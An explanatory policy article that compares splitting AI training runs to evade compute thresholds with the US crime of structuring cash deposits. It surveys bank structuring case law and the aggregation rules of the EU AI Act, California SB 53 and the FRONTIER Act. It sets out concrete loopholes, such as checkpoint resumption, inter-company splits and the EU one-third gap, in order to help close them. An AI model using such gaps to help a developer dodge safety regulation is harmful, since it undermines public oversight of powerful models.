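# Anti-structuring offenses for AI training split to evade compute thresholds

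## Compute thresholds and the problem of split training

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. For example, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations might have to publish safety documents or answer to a regulator. Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, and a developer could try to do so by splitting a large training run into smaller ones. US banking law had a similar problem. Banks must file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers made several smaller deposits to avoid the report. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions to evade the reporting requirement. This crime, now at 31 U.S.C. 5324, is called structuring.

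An anti-structuring offense for AI would apply the idea to model training. As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted one. There are a handful of compute thresholds, some in force and some only proposed, and a small literature on how developers might evade them by splitting up training.

### What a threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

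A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During a training run, chips repeatedly pass batches of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions and adjust the weights to reduce that error. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the compute with a rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take about ten weeks.

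That much hardware is unlikely to run for ten weeks without a breakdown, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can continue. After a failure, they load the latest checkpoint and resume. They could also resume a month later, on other machines, or under another company's name. Probably the most important technical fact about splitting is that the training already done is saved in a file, and anyone who has the file can add to it.

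Developers also divide training for reasons unrelated to law. They train almost every modern model in stages, starting with pre-training on a broad mass of data, followed by fine-tuning on narrower material and often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers and trains it to give answers that score well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the later stages as using far less compute than pre-training. That was fair for the models of its time, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. In distributed training, a developer trains one model on hardware at several sites. Each site processes its own share of the data, and the sites exchange updates to keep their copies of the model in sync.

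The field has no agreed standard for measuring the compute used to train a model. Estimates commonly cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act, by contrast, uses a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model can therefore fall below a threshold under one counting method and above it under another, even when no one has tried to evade it.

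### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for using compute as a legal trigger starts from scaling laws, the observed mathematical relationship between training compute and a model's prediction error. As developers add compute, along with data and weights, the error falls fairly smoothly. The model's practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Either way, legislators can expect that models trained with more compute will tend to be more capable, and that developers cannot say in advance exactly how.

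Compute also has practical advantages over a direct measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, as in the sum above, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model. A regulator can check the amount of compute afterwards. Because compute is expensive, a threshold excludes small firms and universities without a separate exemption. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on the chips in the example would cost about $140 million.

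Compute thresholds are still a proxy, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends them only as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, mainly because of algorithmic progress. Research it cites found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later. A developer could then fall below every threshold now in force just by using better algorithms, which no sensible offense would punish. An anti-structuring rule can protect a threshold from developers who arrange their work to avoid it, but not from becoming outdated as algorithms improve.

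### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The thresholds that matter now are in European law, in the laws of two US states, or only proposed. The lowest in the table comes from a treaty drafted outside government, Aaron Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which states would prohibit large training runs.

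| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Report to the European Commission; safety duties, including model evaluations and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Public transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from the largest developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted; duties begin January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports from large developers |
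| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Proposed; since revised | Safety framework and yearly outside audit for large developers |
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Proposed | Ban; advance reporting for smaller runs, from 10²² |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, so a developer who split a training run to stay under it could not be sure of avoiding the classification.

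The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, prints the threshold as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, gives the intended figure of 10²⁶. Trahan has since rewritten the bill, and the new version could set a different threshold. According to Targeted News Service, she released a summary of it on 19 November and promised the full text later.

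The July text also sets a financial test. The duties in the table apply to a "large frontier developer", which must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Together with its affiliates, it must also have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. An affiliate is a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another. A developer seeking to avoid the bill could therefore try to split its revenue or spending as well as its compute.

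The incentive to split training depends on the obligations in the last column. Splitting takes engineering time, causes delay, and exposes the company to embarrassment or worse if it comes out. SB 53 mostly requires documents, and the leading developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them, so a rational company would rarely split training to avoid it. A licensing requirement or a ban would create a stronger incentive, and US proposals have begun to move in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, with government approval required before a developer can release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. If bills like these pass with compute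 thresholds, companies will have a reason to evade them that they mostly lack today.

### Three ways to split

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, define compute structuring as developers splitting or modifying computing workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". "Modifying" includes keeping a workload whole but altering it to look different. Developers can split workloads across time, companies or suppliers.

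A developer can split training across successive runs by using checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. The developer stops below the threshold, declares the run finished, and later starts a "new" run from the checkpoint. The hypothetical model above, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would become three runs of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each run on its own is under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the final model is essentially the same as if it had been trained in a single run. A cumulative count like the EU's is the obvious solution, provided the regulator learns that the runs belong together.

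Companies can also split training between them. One firm trains a base model, and a second firm, which may be an affiliate or just a contractual partner, continues training it. Each can truthfully report that its own computing stayed below the threshold. Under a bill like FRONTIER, the arrangement might also get around the money test, because the bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates but not of independent partners. Such an arrangement can look exactly like ordinary business, since companies often build on one another's models. A model's lineage, the record of which models and checkpoints went into it, shows that two firms' work is connected but doesn't show the reason.

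A developer may also carry out what is plainly a single run over the threshold while renting the chips through several cloud accounts or from several providers, so that each provider sees a modest customer. Unlike dividing the work among runs or companies, which is an attempt to keep the legal duty from applying, this leaves the developer's duty in place and keeps others from noticing it. If the law also requires cloud providers to report large customers, as banks report large cash deposits, the split keeps the provider's duty from arising too. This case most closely resembles the cash offense, because a customer has arranged its transactions so that an intermediary does not file a report.

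The resemblance has a limit that affects all three methods. Two deposits of $9,000 always add up to $18,000, but two training runs add up only if something passes between them, such as a checkpoint or a stream of updates. Two runs with nothing in common produce two smaller models, and a regulator has no reason to treat them as one large model. An offense for AI would therefore have to address the link between the runs as much as their size.

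### From bank deposits to training runs

Researchers first borrowed from banking law the duties it places on banks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) started from a gap in US export controls. The rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips through the cloud, and American cloud firms did not have to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim proposed adapting the know-your-customer rule, which requires banks to establish a client's identity. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile. A threshold in total operations suited this purpose because providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts readily into FLOP.

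Egan and Heim wrote that providers would need to work with each other and with government to keep customers from getting around the threshold. They also asked for official guidance on how far cloud companies may share information without breaching US antitrust law. This guidance matters because a provider running a third of a training run can't tell that it is a third unless its competitors share information about the rest.

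A year later, a larger group that included Egan and Heim generalised the argument. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) compares cloud companies to other private firms that governments already use as regulatory intermediaries. Airlines check passengers' identities, and under international rules against money laundering, financial institutions keep records, verify customers and act to stop illicit flows. The paper argues that a provider can probably tell from billing data and basic information about hardware use whether a workload is large-scale training and how much compute it has consumed, without reading the customer's code or data. The group listed making this classification robust against customers who try to defeat it as an unsolved problem. They also recognised that an AI company with its own data centers might claim to have no provider and no customer, and they wanted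 the rules to cover such internal use.

Fist co-wrote that paper and then, with Seferis, the 2026 paper, which takes the term "structuring" in its title from the depositor's crime. Their definition depends on purpose, as the cash statute does, so a developer who trains in three stages for engineering reasons has not structured anything. Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is probably both feasible and practical, on what they describe as realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do. But detecting a split does not establish whether the person behind it has committed a wrong, which is a question for criminal law.

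It is unclear whether anyone has yet split a training effort to stay under a threshold. Seferis and Fist reason from possible forms of structuring and possible adversaries, a natural method given that successful structuring would leave no filing behind. The thresholds are also new, and California's took effect only in January 2026. Better-known disputes over getting around US compute controls concern the chips themselves. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. If the allegation is right, it shows how far some buyers will go to get controlled hardware, but it is weak evidence of what a developer would do just to avoid publishing a safety framework.

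## How the crime of structuring cash deposits works

A US bank must report large cash transactions to the Treasury. The bank's customer doesn't have to report anything. But it is a crime for the customer to try to evade the requirement by causing the bank not to file a report, causing it to file a false or incomplete one, or structuring a transaction so that no report is required.

### The bank's report and the aggregation rule

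Cash transactions of more than $10,000 trigger a currency transaction report, whether they are deposits, withdrawals or other payments. The report gives investigators and tax officials a record of where large amounts of cash enter and leave the banking system, and it doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. The threshold dates from 1970, and inflation has made it much easier to reach. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that members of Congress were still pressing the Treasury for an increase in July 2026.

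Under the Treasury's aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Without this rule, a customer could avoid the reporting threshold by splitting a deposit between two visits. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, and includes transactions at all its branches. Cash deposited at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day, so $6,000 deposited on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday make a reportable total of $12,000.

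Whether a bank must add cash deposits together depends on what it knows. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's. The bank must report the $11,000 total only if it knows that the same man made both deposits. The rule is less clear for companies with a common owner. FinCEN considered three businesses that had the same main owner and paid all their employees from a single account. It advised that whether a bank should add such businesses' cash together depends on all the facts and circumstances.

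### Splitting $27,000

Suppose a customer has $27,000 in cash. If she deposits all of it on Monday, the bank files a report and the deposit is legal. If she deposits $9,000 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the bank doesn't have to file a report, because each deposit is below the threshold and the aggregation rule covers only one business day. But if she split the money to avoid a report, she has committed a federal crime. FinCEN describes this pattern as one of the two basic forms of structuring, and notes that the deposits meet the definition even though the bank need not add them together.

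She could split the same money in other ways:

| How the $27,000 reaches the bank | Does a bank owe a report? | Crime if done to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 on each of three days, at one bank | No | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of three banks, on one day | No | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank, on one day | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person | Yes |
| $9,000 from each of three friends, at one bank on one day | Yes, if the bank knows the friends are acting for one person | Yes, including for friends who share the purpose |

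None of these would be a crime if done for a different purpose. A shopkeeper who takes in about $9,000 a day and banks it every evening makes the same three deposits as a customer hiding $27,000. The FFIEC's *Structuring*, an appendix to the manual US bank examiners use, says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank should not assume that structuring has occurred, but should review the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

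### Why Congress created the offense

Before 1986, prosecutors had to charge people who split deposits under general criminal laws, and courts disagreed about whether those laws applied. In the best-known failed prosecution, Theodore Anzalone had bought three $8,500 checks from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank on a single day in November 1980, one at its East Boston branch and two from different tellers at its Hanover Street branch. Between November 18 and December 1 he bought nine more, for $75,000 in total and none above $10,000. The checks paid for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank reported none of the purchases. Prosecutors did not charge the bank. They charged Anzalone with concealing a material fact from the government and with causing the bank to fail in its duty to report.

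A jury convicted Anzalone on both charges, but the appeals court reversed the convictions. In *United States v. Anzalone*, Judge Torruella (1985) began from the principle that a criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. Congress had allowed the Treasury to demand reports from the bank and from "any other participant in the transaction". The Treasury had demanded them only from banks, so a customer reading the rules would naturally conclude that he had no duty to report. The First Circuit (1985) also cited a 1981 report to Congress in which the government's own auditors said the regulations did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction into smaller ones. The court wrote that if the government wanted customers to disclose structured transactions, it should "require so in plain language".

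One judge agreed with the result but distinguished between the purchases. He saw nothing criminal in buying an $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday, since the customer only avoids creating a duty for the bank to report. He was more troubled by the three checks Anzalone bought on a single day. He thought the bank already had a duty to report those, because the instructions on the reporting form required it to add up same-day transactions it knew about, and Anzalone might have hoped that it wouldn't notice. Both kinds of conduct are now crimes, under separate clauses of the statute.

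Other courts had upheld convictions for splitting cash, so whether a customer could go to prison for it depended on where in the country he did it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of a bank's chairman who had divided $45,000 in cash for an accomplice into five bundles of $9,000, although he, unlike Anzalone, owed duties to the bank. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of ordinary customers who had kept each transaction below $10,000. A Department of Justice brief lists decisions from the Second and Tenth Circuits on the same side, and from the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth on the other.

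In *Money Laundering Crimes Act of 1986* (1986), the report on its bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee set out to end the disagreement by codifying *Tobon-Builes* and negating *Anzalone*. The report reprints a letter from John Bolton, then an assistant attorney general, who wrote that the recent decisions allowed the launderers "commonly called 'smurfs'" to operate with impunity. Smurfs carry the small deposits from bank to bank. Congress created the offense that October as part of a larger drug law, and the offense applied to transactions completed from late January 1987.

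### The purpose of evading

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, defines the offense. It forbids three acts, but only when a person does them "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". A similar phrase introduces the parallel offenses for cash payments to ordinary businesses, which have their own reporting duty, and for cash that crosses the border.

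The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a person who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days. The person is liable if the aim is to keep the banks from filing reports, but not otherwise. The committee added that someone who splits $2,000 into four $500 transactions commits no offense, because no bank would have reported a single $2,000 transaction.

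The customer must therefore know that banks report large cash transactions. After the Supreme Court decided *Ratzlaf v. United States* in 1994, prosecutors also had to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year, as the Department of Justice's *Structuring* recounts.

### The three forbidden acts

The ban on causing a bank not to file a report applies when the bank already owes one. The customer with $27,000 would break this rule if she went to three branches of one bank on the same day, hoping nobody would connect the deposits. She would break it even if the bank connected them and filed on time, because the statute also covers attempts. Congress included attempts because a bank then had 15 days to file, so no violation existed until that period ended. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that launderers might have fled by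 then.

A customer can also break the law without splitting a deposit, by causing the bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement. The report must name both the person making the deposit and the person whose money it is. If a courier deposits $50,000 of a company's cash and says the money is his own to keep the company's name out of the report, the bank files on time and reports the right amount but names the wrong owner.

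The third act is to structure a transaction, or to assist in structuring one. Section 5324 doesn't define "structure", and banks complained that they couldn't tell what it covered. The Treasury responded with a definition in January 1989, reprinted for savings institutions in the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989). Almost the same text is now at 31 CFR 1010.100(xx). A person structures a transaction by conducting, or attempting to conduct, one or more cash transactions

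- alone, with other people or on their behalf,
- in any amount,
- at one or more financial institutions,
- on one or more days, and
- in any manner,

for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements. The definition adds that the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. Every item in the list makes the offense wider, and only the purpose narrows it.

A single transaction can count as structuring. In one of the Treasury's examples, a customer learns at the counter that the bank intends to file a report and asks for some of the cash back to bring the deposit down to $10,000 or less. In another, a customer makes one deposit before 2 p.m. and a second after it, at a bank whose business day changes at 2 p.m. In a third, a customer deposits $8,000 a day from Monday to Thursday and has the whole $32,000 wired abroad on Friday. The wire transfer suggests that the customer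 thought of the money as one sum all along, though it doesn't make the deposits criminal.

Banks also worried that a teller who explained the reporting rules would be "assisting" a customer to avoid a report. The Treasury answered that tellers may explain the law but may not advise customers how to evade it. A teller may say that the bank reports cash above $10,000, that it doesn't report smaller amounts, and that splitting money to evade the report is illegal. If the customer then decides to deposit only $9,000, the teller's explanation does not count as assisting. A bank is liable only if it knows what the customer is attempting and helps. But under the doctrine of willful blindness, a bank that suspects structuring and deliberately asks no questions may count as knowing.

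### Avoiding and evading

The obvious defense to a structuring charge is that the customer stayed within the rules. Ronald and Betty Davenport raised it after a jury convicted them over their handling of about $100,000 in cash. Over two weeks in November 1987, they made ten deposits, each under $10,000 and together worth $81,500, at several branches of two banks. Betty Davenport, a bank teller, had asked about her bank's reporting practice beforehand. She told an Internal Revenue Service agent that one purpose of the separate deposits was to avoid a report. One bank filed a report anyway, because the couple had used more than one of its branches on the same day and the bank added those deposits together.

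On appeal, the Davenports compared themselves to taxpayers, who may lawfully avoid tax by arranging their affairs to owe less but commit the crime of evasion if they hide income. They argued that, apart from the slip, no bank had owed a report on their deposits, so they had evaded nothing. Posner (1991), in *United States v. Davenport*, rejected the comparison. One of his answers is that tax avoidance is lawful and money laundering is not. That is a little hasty, since nobody had established where the Davenports' money came from and the statute doesn't require anyone to. His better answer relies on the structure of section 5324. If customers were guilty only when a bank owed a report, the ban on causing a bank not to file would cover every case, and the separate ban on structuring would be redundant. Congress added the ban on structuring to reach people who, like the Davenports, treat the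 one-day limit as a "safe haven".

The defendants also argued that "structuring" was too vague a word for a criminal statute, at least before the Treasury defined it. Posner disliked the word too, but he thought the context gave it an exact meaning, which was altering the form of a transaction so that the bank's duty to report never arises. He added that the government had conceded it must prove the defendants knew the reporting rules and deliberately set out to evade them. A person confused about what the statute covered would lack that knowledge and could not be guilty. The purpose requirement also helps answer the fair-warning objection that had freed Anzalone.

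### Why lawful money is no defense

Section 5324 does not mention where the cash came from, so prosecutors need only show that the customer was evading a report. The separate federal money-laundering statute, 18 U.S.C. 1956, also covers some structuring, but it applies to the proceeds of designated crimes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026) explains.

Prosecutors do bring structuring cases without alleging that the cash came from crime. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man who made cash transactions of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks. The jury convicted him over two transactions on a single day. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* summarizes a 2009 case in which a federal judge found the defendant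 guilty of structuring. Prosecutors brought no laundering charge because they had no indication that the cash came from anything illegal.

A lawful source for the cash is no defense to structuring, because the government can't tell lawful and unlawful cash apart in advance and so collects reports on both. If it were a defense, prosecutors would have to trace the money before they could punish someone for hiding it, and they would lack a report that would have helped them trace it. The offense therefore also reaches people who have done nothing else wrong, which became a public controversy when the authorities seized small businesses' accounts.

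The source of the money still matters as evidence of the depositor's purpose. The Davenports said they had inherited theirs from Ronald's father, but witnesses testified that the father had spent his last six months living in a car and had been buried at public expense. Posner held that the jury could properly hear this testimony. A real inheritance of that size would have owed no estate tax, so the couple would have had no reason to hide it, whereas people with stolen money would.

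### What counts as one offense, and the penalties

Prosecutors had charged the Davenports with conspiracy, one count of structuring for the ten deposits as a whole, and a further count for each deposit. Posner threw out the ten counts for individual deposits. He reasoned that the statute forbids structuring a transaction, not making deposits, and that there was only one transaction here, the receipt and deposit of the $100,000. The government's approach would make a person who split a sum into 100 deposits ten times as guilty as one who split it into ten, and Posner could find no reason for that. Smaller deposits may be harder for a bank to notice and add together, but a larger number of them leaves a thicker paper trail. In the later case of David Dashney, Judge Moore records that his court had relied on *Davenport* to vacate one of Dashney's two structuring convictions.

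The court therefore totaled the cash differently from the way a bank does. A bank adds up the transactions it knows about in one business day. The court counted all the cash that came from one hoard, across two weeks and two banks, including $18,500 that the Davenports had not yet deposited.

The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both. It rises to ten years and a doubled fine if the person structures while violating another federal law, or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The source of the money can therefore affect the sentence, even though it doesn't affect guilt. A pattern of structuring lawful money may also trigger the higher maximum, because structuring is itself illegal. When Congress revised very similar wording elsewhere in the same law, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the wording covered any illegal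 activity involving the required amount. How courts count offenses also matters, because at today's five-year maximum, ten separate counts would expose a defendant to fifty years. The Davenports each received twelve months, and the loss of ten counts did not shorten their sentences, because the trial judge had treated those counts as describing the same crime.

### The bank's duty and the customer's crime

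Under the 1986 law, a customer still doesn't have to file anything or tell the bank that Tuesday's deposit belongs with Monday's. She may keep her cash at home, or deposit part of it for any reason other than evading a report. If she does structure her deposits, she is not liable as an accomplice of the bank, which has typically done nothing wrong. In *U.S. v. Paul*, a later appeals decision, the court said that whether the bank had to file a report is "wholly irrelevant" to whether the customer structured.

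Banks' duties did not expand along with the crime. When the Treasury published its definition of structuring in 1989, banks feared they would have to track cash from one day to the next. The Treasury replied that they would not, but that a bank that suspects structuring should tell the authorities. Banks are still liable for their own failures to report. *United States v. Bank of New England* concerned a bank's conviction for not reporting a cash withdrawal of more than $10,000 that a customer had made with several smaller checks.

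When cash crosses the US border, the person moving it must file the report, whereas the bank files it for a deposit. In *United States v. Morales-Vasquez* (Garwood, 1990), the appellant had pleaded guilty to failing to report that he was taking more than $10,000 out of the country. The regulations normally count the total a person moves in one calendar day, but a definition in the eCFR extends the count to "one or more days" if the person is trying to evade the report. Someone who carries $9,000 out of the country on each of three days for that purpose must therefore report $27,000. Splitting bank deposits to evade a report is also a crime, but the customer's purpose never requires the bank to file one.

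Under the AI laws now in force, a developer is itself responsible for the required reports and safety documents, so it is in the traveler's position rather than the depositor's.

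## Counting split training as one

Splitting a training run does not help a developer evade a compute threshold if the law already adds the pieces together. Training runs are harder to add up than cash deposits, which each have an owner, an amount and a date. A run may start from another company's checkpoint, use text generated by a third company's model, and finish two years after the run it continues. A compute threshold therefore needs an aggregation rule to determine which runs count as one, and existing laws and bills differ considerably on this.

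### Adding up the operations

Engineers usually write the rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per weight per token, as

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text. The six comes from the work the chips do on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only the active ones.

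Because the formula simply multiplies by D, cutting the training text into pieces doesn't change the total. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer trains it in three successive runs on a third of the text each, every run takes 4 × 10²⁵ and the sum is still 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the model grows between runs, each run has its own N and D, and the total is

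C = 6N₁D₁ + 6N₂D₂ + … + 6NₖDₖ

with one term for each of the k training runs in the model's lineage. An aggregation rule is in effect a decision about which terms belong in this sum.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith after using 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. Most developers are far from the threshold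 and can ignore this margin, but a developer splitting a run to finish just below the threshold will want to use it.

### Which stages count

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute. That is plainly right for a single developer, who can't avoid the threshold by stopping at a checkpoint and giving the next run a new name.

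California also sets no time limit. A bank's total resets each business day, but a developer's keeps growing for as long as it builds on the same model. This prevents developers from evading the threshold by spreading training over a long period, but it also affects companies that aren't splitting anything. A company that trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used 1.5 × 10²⁵ a year to update it would cross the threshold in the third year of updates, even though its largest single run used only 6 × 10²⁵.

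The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has almost the same sentence, but it counts any "substantial modification" where California counts "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature. More pre-training doesn't change how a model is deployed, so a developer that resumed pre-training from a checkpoint could argue that the second run doesn't count because it wasn't fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a substantial modification.

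That argument would probably fail. A court could treat the resumed run as part of the original, and the definition is written for models already over the threshold, which the checkpoint was not. The bill also directs the Commerce Department to issue criteria for substantial modifications. Still, resuming from a checkpoint is the most obvious way to split a run, and a drafter could remove the doubt by explicitly listing continued pre-training.

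The EU has the broadest count, because a recital in the AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider (roughly, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market) does to the model afterwards, even after release, counts as part of the same model. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its use of compute throughout the model's life, so it can't claim it didn't know that a later run took the total over the threshold.

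The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. However, the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means.

### Whose computing counts

A rule that adds up training stages may still fail if different companies carry them out. Under SB 53, most duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of computing for that model. Because the definition covers intended use, a developer who plans three runs from the outset is covered when it starts the first. But a company is a frontier developer only if its own share of the computing exceeds the threshold, however much went into the model in total.

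SB 53 defines affiliates, but uses the definition only to add up revenue. A "large frontier developer", which must publish a safety framework, is a frontier developer that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test applies only to a company that has passed the compute test on its own. A corporate group could therefore have billions in pooled revenue and no frontier developer among its members. New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the act will have the same problem wherever it uses the same wording.

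The July text of the FRONTIER Act likewise pools affiliates' money but not their compute. It does the same for a higher tier of "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its definition of an affiliate also contains a slip. Every part of the definition refers to control through an intermediary, so read literally, it leaves out the simplest kind of affiliate, a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. California's version covers control "directly or indirectly".

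The Commission's guidelines count work that others do on the provider's behalf, whether or not they are affiliates. If company A has company B develop a model and A then sells it, A is the provider. If a consortium has several organisations build a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would look at each case. When it is unclear whether the provider or someone else has modified a model, who controls the weights may be an important factor. Unlike a rule about affiliates, this approach can reach two companies with different owners that are working on one project. But the regulator has to find out who was working for whom, whereas ownership is usually a matter of record.

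The best example of a rule centred on common control concerns buildings. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes certain safeguards. It defines a data center as everything on a single site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", that is owned or operated by the same entity or by entities under common control. One branch of the definition covers facilities above 20 megawatts that have very dense server racks or certain kinds of liquid cooling.

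Suppose a company builds four such halls of 15 megawatts side by side and puts each in a separate subsidiary. Under the bill they are a single 60-megawatt data center, and nobody has to show why the company divided them. If the company uses the halls to develop or run AI models "at scale", they are covered whatever their power. It is less clear whether "otherwise connected" covers data centers hundreds of miles apart that train one model over a network link. A regulator might call them connected, but the phrase follows "contiguous" and "adjacent", so a court might well limit it to physical neighbors.

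A legislature could write a similar rule for compute by adding the phrase "together with its affiliates", which SB 53 already uses for revenue, to the compute test. Unlike the revenue test, the compute test would also have to require that the runs contribute to the same model. Otherwise, two sister companies that each trained an unrelated model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would together count as having trained a frontier model, even though neither model crosses the threshold.

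### Building on another company's model

Neither common control nor work on another's behalf connects a company to strangers whose weights it downloaded. The European Commission has a separate test for this case. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The law firm Orrick reads the test as applying only to such downstream companies, so the original provider can't turn its own later training into a "new" model by making it large enough (*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

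The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations spent on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California Assembly analysis. The two thresholds are equal when the original model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fraction is more lenient for larger models. Under the fraction, a company could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming its provider.

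The one-third test leaves a gap just under the EU threshold. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.4 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added only 30 percent, so on these numbers neither has to notify the Commission.

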